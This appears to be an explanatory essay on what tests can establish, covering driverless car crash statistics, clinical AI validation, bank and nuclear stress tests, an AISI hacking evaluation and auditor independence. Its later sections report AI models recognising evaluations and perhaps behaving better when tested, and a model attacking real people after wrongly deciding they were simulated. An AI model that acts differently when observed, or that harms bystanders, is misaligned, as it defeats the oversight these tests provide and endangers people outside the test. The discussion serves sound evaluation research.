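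A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them.

The table also shows why a fleet's injury rate becomes clear long before its death rate. Measuring either rate to within 20% takes 96 events, but reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet accumulates 96 of them in about one seventieth of the distance. The distance also depends on the size of the improvement, since confirming that a fleet caused 5% fewer deaths than human drivers would take 215 billion miles, while a very large improvement would show up much sooner.

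### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places (about 180 instead of about 1,020). It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

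The injury figure has changed by only two percentage points since an early comparison. According to the history in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), that comparison was made after 7.1 million miles and put the reduction at 80%. The fleet has since driven 38 times as far, and Waymo has refined its method.

Waymo chose the method, and its researchers wrote the main papers behind it. But federal regulators require the crash reports, and anyone can download the data and redo the calculations. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an outside check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed reports of incidents involving several companies' driverless cars between 2021 and 2024. They kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, 22% of the total. Waymo's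 cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. The injury crash rate for Waymo's cars was 81% lower.

Nobody died in those 64 crashes, but this is weak evidence of a low death rate. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so over 50 million miles they would have averaged 1.1 and had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo has now driven more than five times as far but still does not publish a separate death rate, because it considers the miles too few. Its total is close to the 275 million miles required in Kalra and Paddock's table, but that figure assumes no deaths. One death, even if a speeding driver hit a stationary robotaxi, would raise the requirement to about 435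 million miles.

### Compared with which drivers?

The size of the improvement depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and counted only crashes in police records. The two comparisons also cover different periods. Waymo's cars had a lower injury crash rate than human drivers in both, by 90% in the first and 76% in the second. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%.

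Both comparisons use average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating them doesn't make a car "safe". Sober, attentive drivers would be a more demanding standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Insurers can compare against newer cars, because they know the age of the vehicles they cover. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes one such study, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. It found that injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models.

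Another objection is that 31 of the 64 cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so there were fewer people in them to hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and airbags inflate even in an empty car. This is a good answer, though it doesn't show exactly how much of the fall in injuries comes from empty seats.

Crash counts also miss failures that don't cause a crash. Smart Cities Dive reports that people have seen Waymo cars drive into flooded streets, pass stopped school buses and get in the way of emergency vehicles. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone still adds a crash-free mile to the record. Waymo's published comparison also excludes motorways, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow.

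NAMIC, a trade association for American insurers, says insurers still need credible figures on the causes and costs of claims before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). The evidence discussed here also concerns only one company, Waymo. No law requires operators to publish their mileage, and Waymo's competitors release little or none, so outsiders cannot work out their crash rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

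### When the test differs from the job

The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use. In a 2016 mailing-list discussion of the RAND figures, one engineer calculated that a million miles without a crash would be enough to match human drivers' crash rate. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, added the condition that the cars must meet "the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers, so a million miles on quiet, dry streets would not count. The assumption can also fail because some AI models can recognise a test and may behave differently in it.

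A well-known example from medicine is a program that warned hospital staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic included it in the electronic patient record software it sells to much of the American hospital system. Hundreds of hospitals used the program before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) compared its warnings with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. External validation means testing a system on data that its developer did not use to build it.

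In Michigan, Epic's sepsis program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. Only about one alarm in eight was correct. Epic had reported that the program would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan the figure was 63%, and guessing would give 50%. These failures were common enough that a few hundred cases from an ordinary hospital would have revealed them. Epic disputed the findings, but in 2022 it released a new version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. That should make the program fit each hospital better, but it also makes each hospital's version slightly different, so one hospital's results are weaker evidence of how the program will perform at another.

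Tests of clinical AI have since become more ambitious, and the best now measure what happens to patients. Kristina Lång and colleagues at Lund University randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. They published the final results in January 2026. Before the women's next screening, doctors found 82 cancers that the AI-supported readings had not caught and 93 that the ordinary readings had not. This showed that AI support was not appreciably worse, by a standard the researchers had set in advance. But chance could easily explain a difference of 11, so even a trial of this size could not establish that AI support reduced the number of missed cancers.

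### Cases that fail together

The arithmetic also assumes that cases are independent. Suppose a supplier tests a scan reader on 3,000 images, 30 from each of 100 patients, and finds no failures. If success depends mainly on the patient, perhaps because scar tissue hides some tumours, the test is closer to 100 independent trials than to 3,000. The rule of three then supports a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 100, rather than below 1 in 1,000.

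Every car in a self-driving fleet runs the same software, so if one mishandles a flooded street, dozens may do the same that evening. Ten million miles driven in one dry summer are less informative than ten million spread over several cities and years.

### What an update does to old evidence

Strictly speaking, test results apply only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini observed that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. The only direct way to rule out such a fault is to run the repaired version for a long time.

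Waymo's published safety record combines all its software versions. The company defends this by noting that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking, and that separating the versions would leave too few miles in each group. Recent versions also account for most of the miles. But the combined record measures the fleet's average safety, which may differ from the current software's safety.

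How much a fleet's record can show about a new software version depends on the kind of failure. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks, so that each version covers 16 million miles. At Waymo's published rates, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about 11. The company could therefore check every version against human drivers, but it would struggle to notice that a new version was 20% worse than the last, because it would be comparing about 13 crashes with 11. Deaths are much rarer, so each version would be replaced with almost no data on how often it causes them.

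To make updates more predictable, the FDA lets the maker of a medical device submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one, under powers that Congress granted in 2022. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. For an AI that reads medical scans, the plan might require every new version to match the old one on a fixed set of scans. This protects against large and common mistakes, but a set of 3,000 scans cannot rule out a new failure that occurs once in 10,000.

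### What other evidence can add

A researcher writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, criticizes Kalra and Paddock for treating mileage as the only evidence of a car's safety, since companies know more than that before they put a car on the road. He and his colleagues instead ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had from the car's design and earlier tests. They still find strong claims hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start.

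In a made-up example, an engineering review leaves a hospital 90% sure that a tool fails once in a million uses, with a 10% chance that some mistake has left it failing once in a thousand. The tool then handles 3,000 cases without a failure. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the 10% chance falls to about 0.5%, because a tool that bad would probably have failed by then. But a tool that fails once in 100,000 uses would almost certainly have passed too, so the hospital still depends on the review to distinguish that rate from one in a million.

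Tests are good at exposing serious mistakes in a safety argument but poor at confirming its most optimistic numbers. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) proposes that engineers treat doubts about such arguments formally. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. If the expert is wrong, the system might, at worst, fail every time. A cautious buyer would have to put the chance of failure on any given use at about 1 in 100, with nearly all of that coming from the expert's 1% doubt.

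A developer's good record provides less assurance about its next product than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method of building software that had succeeded in all n previous uses. Someone with no other information should put the chance of success on the next use at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, the next product would still have a one in twelve chance of falling short.

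Engineers combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument of the kind DNV calls for. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says the claims must be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For example, somebody can check the claim that a tool finds 95% of lung tumours larger than a centimetre on three particular scanners, but not the claim that it "is safe".

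Waymo prepares a safety case before it releases its software, then uses the crash record to check whether the case was right. It also has some evidence about deaths that doesn't depend on mileage. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but it covers only crashes that human drivers had caused, and a driverless car might have fatal crashes of a kind that no human driver would.

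The most practical step is often to design the process so that the AI doesn't have to be as reliable. In the NHS hospitals, staff had to finish their own reading of a scan before they saw the tool's reading. A cancer then goes unnoticed only if both miss it, so a tool that misses one in twenty can still be useful, and a few hundred cases are enough to test whether it meets that standard. The benefit shrinks if staff and the tool tend to miss the same tumours, or if staff read less carefully because they expect the tool to catch what they miss.

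### Getting the same result twice

A test is reproducible if another competent team can repeat it and get results that agree within a stated uncertainty. With AI, some disagreement is only chance. Suppose a laboratory runs a driving system through 1,000 simulated scenarios and it fails in 30 of them, or 3%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011

or about one percentage point, so the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%. If a second laboratory draws its own 1,000 scenarios and finds 4.2%, the two results are compatible. To shrink the margin to a tenth of a point, a laboratory would need about 112,000 scenarios. A supplier who advertises 3% against a competitor's 3.5% on a test of this size has not shown that its product is better.

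If two laboratories test a system on the same scenarios and get different results, the choice of scenarios cannot explain the difference, but the system itself may vary between runs. General-purpose AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Engineers can turn this randomness off, but small rounding differences between runs may still change an answer.

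Testers also make choices that they don't always report, such as the wording of the instructions, the exact model version, the time limit and the number of attempts. The number of attempts alone can change a score greatly. Suppose a model completes a task on 80% of attempts, independently each time. A tester who allows one attempt reports 80%, one who allows five and counts any success reports nearly 100%, and one who requires all five to succeed reports 33%. All three report honestly, but a buyer who sees only the score cannot tell which method produced it.

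Even a model that rarely makes mistakes may not be consistent. If a model gets an easy question right on 97% of tries, it would get five independent tries all right only 86% of the time. In practice, errors tend to cluster on particular questions. A hospital will put thousands of similar scans through the same system, so it needs to know how often the system gets an easy one wrong.

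## When does a stress test deserve to be believed?

A test under ordinary conditions can show how often a system fails in ordinary use, but not how close it is to failing much more often. Stress tests deliberately worsen conditions to find that out. Supervisors ran them on banks during and after the 2008 financial crisis, and European regulators ran them on nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The test that reassured people most applied less stress than at least one of the others.

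### The breaking point and the margin

In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a full-size 777 upwards until they broke. Regulators require an airliner's wings to carry 150% of the heaviest load engineers expect in service, and these broke at 154%. When Airbus did the same with its A380 in 2006, a wing broke at 145%, and the company added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement. Breaking the wings showed how much margin they had, which thousands of ordinary flights could not have shown.

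Testers can stress software in a similar way. Suppose that two programs for reading scans each find 95% of the tumours in clear images, and that testers then blur the images step by step. The first program still finds 90% when the blur is three times as bad as anything the hospital's scanners produce. The second drops to 60% when the blur is only slightly worse than usual, a sudden drop of the kind nuclear engineers call a cliff edge. The two programs would score the same on an ordinary test, but the second has hardly any margin.

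Stress tests also partly avoid the rule of three, under which showing that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p failure-free cases. Failures are common under harsh conditions, so a few hundred cases may be enough to expose a weakness. But to estimate the everyday failure rate from the result, testers need to know how often such conditions arise, and they can apply only the stresses they have thought of.

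### The American bank test of 2009

At the end of 2008, shares in American financial companies were worth about a third of their early 2007 value. Investors knew that banks had lost a great deal on bad loans, but not which banks had lost too much to survive. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve and two other supervisors tested the 19 largest banks, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

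A bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs its losses. The supervisors assumed a recession deeper than forecasters expected, estimated each bank's losses and earnings over two years, and checked whether enough capital would remain. For example, a hypothetical bank might have $100 billion of loans and $8 billion of capital. If it would lose $9 billion and earn $3 billion in that recession, it would have $2 billion of capital left, or 2% of its loans. One of the American pass marks was 4% of assets weighted by their riskiness, so this bank would need about $2 billion more.

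In May 2009 the supervisors published results for each bank. They estimated that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Those ten had a month to write a plan and six months to raise the money. The Treasury had already promised to provide whatever private investors would not. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* (Ong and Pazarbasioglu, 2014) reports that financial shares fell 13.7% in roughly the six months before the results and rose 19.1% in the six months after.

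### European banks that passed and then needed rescue

European supervisors ran similar tests in 2010 and 2011 with much less success.

| | US, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with results | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Banks that fell short | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Severity of the assumed recession | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Public money promised in advance | Yes | Not for Europe as a whole | Not for Europe as a whole |
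| Share prices in the six months before | −13.7% | −0.3% | −19.5% |
| Share prices in the six months after | +19.1% | +2.3% | −21.7% |

Severity here means how far growth would fall below the forecast, measured in standard deviations of growth over the previous 30 years.

The seven banks that failed the EU stress test in July 2010 were short of only €3.5 billion in capital between them. Bank shares rose 2% on the next trading day, according to *EU bank stress tests* (2010), a note from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Four months later Ireland asked for an international bailout. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) recounts that two Irish banks that had passed the test turned out to need much more capital, most of which came from the Irish government.

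In 2010, investors worried that a government might fail to repay its debts. Yet the testers marked down only the government bonds that banks held for trading, not the much larger amount that banks planned to keep. National supervisors also defined capital differently, which made the test easier to pass in some countries than in others.

The 2011 test was tougher. It assumed a deeper recession and higher borrowing costs, and used one strict definition of capital. Accounts differ on whether it covered the government bonds that banks planned to keep. Ong and Pazarbasioglu say it left them out, while the Reserve Bank of Australia says banks had to set money aside for losses on them. The Reserve Bank gives the exact assumptions, so it is probably right about the rules. But the test assumed that governments' credit ratings would fall, not that any government would default.

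Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the 2011 stress test with a capital ratio of about 10% in the bad scenario, twice the pass mark. Three months later, governments had to rescue it. Dexia had funded long-term loans with short-term borrowing, and its lenders stopped renewing. The testers had assumed that borrowing would become more expensive but had not checked whether each bank could borrow at all, so Dexia's high capital ratio did not show that it could survive losing its lenders.

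National supervisors also undermined the results as they came out by announcing that the eight failing banks would have passed if the test had counted other funds. A German bank that would have failed withdrew shortly before publication.

### Why did investors believe the American test?

Ong and Pazarbasioglu, economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), give five conditions for a credible stress test in a crisis:

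- People see the testers and their overseers as independent and competent.
- The scenario is harsh but plausible, and covers the main dangers.
- All firms take the same test at the same time, so that outsiders can compare them.
- The published results are detailed enough to separate strong firms from weak ones.
- The authorities make clear early on what will happen to firms that fail, and who will pay.

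They compared these conditions with tests in the United States, the European Union, Ireland and Spain. They counted a test as effective if, over the following six months, bank shares held steady or rose, daily price swings became smaller, and insurance against a government default did not become more expensive.

The American test succeeded by this measure although it did badly on the first two conditions. The banks' own supervisors ran it without outside oversight. Its recession was the mildest in the table, and critics said at the time that it was close to what forecasters already expected. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, worse than the 8.9% in the adverse scenario. Europe's tests used deeper recessions and had a European body overseeing the national supervisors, yet they convinced fewer people. The clearest American advantages were a definite plan and the money to carry it out.

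Spain needed outsiders to test its banks in 2012. American supervisors could still rely on their own reputation, but Spain's had lost credibility after Spanish banks passed earlier tests and then got into trouble. In June two consulting firms published estimates of how much capital the banks needed, but investors remained sceptical until July, when other European governments agreed to lend the money. One of the firms then ran a more detailed test, after outside auditors and property valuers had checked the banks' loans.

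A promise of money for banks that fail a stress test probably helps in two ways. Investors need not fear that a bad result will mean a collapse, and testers have less reason to pass a weak bank if they know it will survive failing the test.

The evidence for this is thin. American shares reached their lowest point in early March 2009, two months before the stress test results, and the Federal Reserve was buying bonds on an enormous scale that spring. BIS could not separate the effect of Europe's 2010 test from that of new international banking rules announced at about the same time. For Ireland, Ong and Pazarbasioglu started counting six months after the results, when the IMF reported good progress on the follow-up, and so recorded a rise of 79%. Spain's two tests were about three months apart, so some of the same weeks count as both "after" the first and "before" the second. Ong and Pazarbasioglu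 themselves say that luck plays a part.

In 2010, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used a more precise method, examining share prices around the announcements themselves. They found that investors had already worked out which American banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares in banks with larger shortfalls than expected did worse. The test therefore seems to have given investors new information as well as reassurance.

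Publishing results can also make a test weaker. The Reserve Bank of Australia observes that supervisors tend to choose milder scenarios when they plan to publish, and that they usually keep stress tests confidential, which lets them try more extreme scenarios without alarming anyone.

Lenders who believe that a bank is sound will lend to it, which helps to keep it sound, so belief in the American test helped to make its results come true. A scan reader does not get better at finding tumours because a hospital believes in it. A merely convincing test can therefore still do some good for a bank, but it may do harm when used for AI.

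### Europe's nuclear plants after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Two weeks later the European Union's leaders called for stress tests of all its nuclear plants. Switzerland and Ukraine joined in, making 17 countries in all.

For the review, each operator first calculated how its plant would cope with the loss of electric power or cooling water, and with earthquakes, floods and extreme weather worse than it was built for. National regulators then checked the operators' work. Finally, specialists from other countries and the European Commission reviewed the regulators' reports and visited some of the plants, finishing in April 2012.

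In the nuclear stress tests, engineers looked for cliff edges, such as the height at which a flood would come over a wall or the hour at which the batteries would run out. There was no pass mark. The tests were closer to bending an aircraft wing than the bank tests were, because they measured how far each plant was from disaster. In October 2012 the European Commission reported that operators at four reactors would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. It found that nearly every plant needed improvements, at an estimated total cost of €10 billion to €25 billion, but did not call for any closures.

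Regulators published the national reports and the international reviews, and held public meetings. But the tests did not cover plans for evacuating people living near a plant, or sabotage, which governments discussed in a separate and much more secretive group.

In a critical review commissioned by Greenpeace and published in May 2012, nuclear consultants Antonia Wenisch and Oda Becker objected that the tests largely ignored ageing equipment and faults that start inside a plant, and did not properly examine aircraft crashes. The tests also relied on the operators' own calculations. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other groups in EU policymaking, was more favourable, but called for urgent attention to emergency planning outside the plants.

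The regulators had reasonable answers to some of this. They check ageing and internal faults in their regular inspections, and operators know their own plants best. They also pointed out that the calculations about losing power apply whether a flood or an aircraft cuts the cables. But an aircraft could also start a fire or damage the reactor building. The international reviewers also found that countries had used different methods to estimate their safety margins, which made plants hard to compare.

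Little evidence suggests that the tests changed public opinion, and no survey seems to have isolated their effect. Some of the largest political decisions came before any results. By the end of June 2011, the German parliament had voted to close all the country's reactors and Italians had rejected nuclear power in a referendum, but operators' final reports were not due until the end of October. The tests made plants safer because engineers learned what to fix, and that is a good reason to run them even if they don't reassure the public.

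### What an AI hacking test can establish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, tests how dangerous the leading AI models could be, partly by having them attack simulated company networks. AISI reported the conditions of one recent test more fully than usual, so readers can see how far those conditions limit the conclusion.

The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. Unlike its earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs at a median cost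 of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 at $429.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a similar network would be. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them from the technical report:

- The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests.
- The network had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responding to the attack.
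- Its software lacked the latest security updates, and one standard protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

The network was also small, with no cloud services or real employees. This gave an attacker fewer ways in but less to navigate, so it is hard to say whether these conditions made the task easier.

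Other conditions held the models back. They had no internet access, and skilled human guidance or a larger budget might have improved their results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes the institute's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what the models can do in the simulation, but a 100% success rate there does not set a floor for attacks on real companies, where defenders might notice and respond.

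The number of runs can also mislead. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, 12 successes in 12 runs show with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time on this network. But every run had the same network and the same setup mistake, so the results are much weaker evidence about other networks. The institute plans to run separate tests next time, starting from outside the network and from inside it.

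The result is still strong evidence of a dangerous ability, because a single success shows that the model has it. A failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent. The institute notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. It is therefore harder for a company to show that its model is harmless than to show that it is powerful.

The test also didn't find a breaking point, since both newer models succeeded every time. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular used tasks of graded difficulty, and the model solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest. These results give a better idea of where the model's ability runs out. They also show how difficult it is to grade tasks for AI, because the model did better on the "hard" tasks than on the "medium" ones. The difference could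 be chance, or the people who graded the tasks may have misjudged which ones are difficult for an AI.

The institute meets the bank condition on detail better than it meets the others. It belongs to the government rather than to an AI company, but it depends on companies to hand over their models. In September 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The institute expects to try Zero Energy on other models but has so far tried it only on OpenAI's, so nobody can yet compare companies as investors compared the 19 American banks.

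OpenAI wrote its own plan for a bad result. It rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and the institute says its results support it. OpenAI then released the model with tighter safeguards and extra checks on people who wanted fewer restrictions. The company deserves credit for giving its own product the most serious rating, but it also set the threshold and chose the response, whereas supervisors did both in the bank tests.

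A power company deciding how worried to be needs to know how well the released model's safeguards work, and a test with them turned off cannot measure that. To find out, testers would have to use the released model to attack a network like the company's while the network's security staff tried to stop them.

### When the tested party recognises the test

A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the system behaves differently when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory by running the car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that tracked things such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the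 American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of two Volkswagens on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. After the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting in September 2015 that it had designed the cars to detect the laboratory test. Part of the problem was that the test was highly reproducible, and a test that never changes is easy to recognise. The European Union has since added emissions tests on the road.

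General-purpose AI models can recognise tests without being programmed to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that advanced models are becoming more difficult for people to oversee. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

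The model may have considered that it was being tested and dismissed the idea, or believed it and behaved as usual, so the 96% figure is not a rate of cheating. The figure also lacks a comparison with real use. If the model wondered about tests just as often during real work, its suspicion would not help it tell the two apart. Volkswagen's software was harmful because it could distinguish laboratory tests from road driving and was designed to behave differently in each.

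Other evidence does connect suspicion with behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as what it wrote. In 43% of the transcripts, the auditors linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The omission is serious because readers cannot tell which way to correct the test results.

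*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers artificially raised or lowered models' awareness of being tested. This changed the models' behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model. Models that mention the test often behave more safely, which would make test results look too good.

A model can also mistake real people for part of a simulation. During a hacking test at the institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.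 The researchers recommend that testers count such behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model appears to think nothing is real. A model that makes this mistake in a test might do the same outside one.

A model that recognises a test could hold back an ability or behave unusually well. Recognition therefore weakens reassuring results most, and these are the results that a hospital or power company wants to rely on. It matters much less when a test shows that a model has an ability. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's network, so it had the ability to do so even if it recognised the test.

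Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real work, and by measuring how much a model's behaviour changes when they alter the clues that it is being tested. They can also check what it does in everyday use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars. A scan reader that only marks images cannot reason about whether it is being tested, but its supplier may have tuned it to a well-known set of scans. A hospital could guard against this by adding old scans with confirmed diagnoses to the daily workload, without telling the supplier which ones they are.

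## What makes a checker independent?

When a hospital slips old scans into the daily workload, it does the checking itself, and the supplier has no influence over the result. But a hospital can't observe how the supplier handles complaints, and a power company can't watch an AI developer train its models. They have to rely on someone else to check, and the company being checked usually has some influence over that person.

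### Six ways to influence a checker

A company can influence a checker in at least six ways, and a checker may be protected from some but not others.

- Who chooses the checker? A supplier of scan readers that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one.
- Who pays? An auditor that reports this year's faults may lose next year's contract.
- Who sets the scope? If the supplier asks only about tumours larger than a centimetre, the auditor won't learn that the software misses smaller ones.
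- Who grants access? An auditor cannot count missed tumours without the complaint files, and may not know which files exist.
- Who may publish? An auditor might find a serious fault and have no right to tell the hospital.
- Who checks the checker? If nobody ever repeats its work, an auditor can skip the measurements and make up plausible ones.

Under European medical device law, certifiers are independent in some ways but not in others. The maker of a scan reader chooses and pays the company that certifies it, called a notified body. But the law sets most of what the notified body must examine, and national authorities appoint these bodies and can withdraw the appointment. Checkers in older industries were also independent only in some ways. The nuclear industry funded INPO's inspectors, but they could go into its plants. The Boeing employees who helped to certify the 737 MAX had plenty of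 access but reported to Boeing's managers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements change what a checker reports comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

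Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual audit. For the plants in the study, a private audit firm visited three times a year, measured the pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The written rules looked strict. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its licence.

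In practice each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and hardly anybody checked the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, which for most of them was less than the measurements alone should have cost. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. The industry had gone to court to abolish the audits, arguing that nobody acted on them.

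All 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions took part. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a reform that changed four things.

| | Old system | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment, which the plant had to accept |
| Fee | The plant paid whatever it had negotiated | A central pool paid a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit |
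| Repeat measurements | Very few | An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the agency's |

Towards the end of the study, the researchers also sent the agency to a random sample of plants still under the old system, to find out how honest the audits there were. In 29% of those audits, the auditor reported a reading within the legal limit when the agency's second measurement was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, probably because a very low reading would have looked suspicious.

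Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The rate of false passes fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked for plants under the reform and plants outside it at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the reform. So the reform seems to have worked by changing auditors' incentives rather than by attracting more honest auditors.

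The reformed plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, in a separate survey of all the plants about six months after the last audit. A standard deviation measures how widely plants differ from one another. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a drop of this size would take a plant from the middle of the ranking to cleaner than about 58% of the others. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator also punished most severely.

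Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Plants could no longer replace an auditor who gave them a bad report. Auditors knew that a second team might follow them, and the better fee gave them more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, probably too few plants per group to give clear answers. The researchers have weaker, non-randomized evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher pay reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. This suggests that the effects of the fee and the repeat measurements may have depended on each other.

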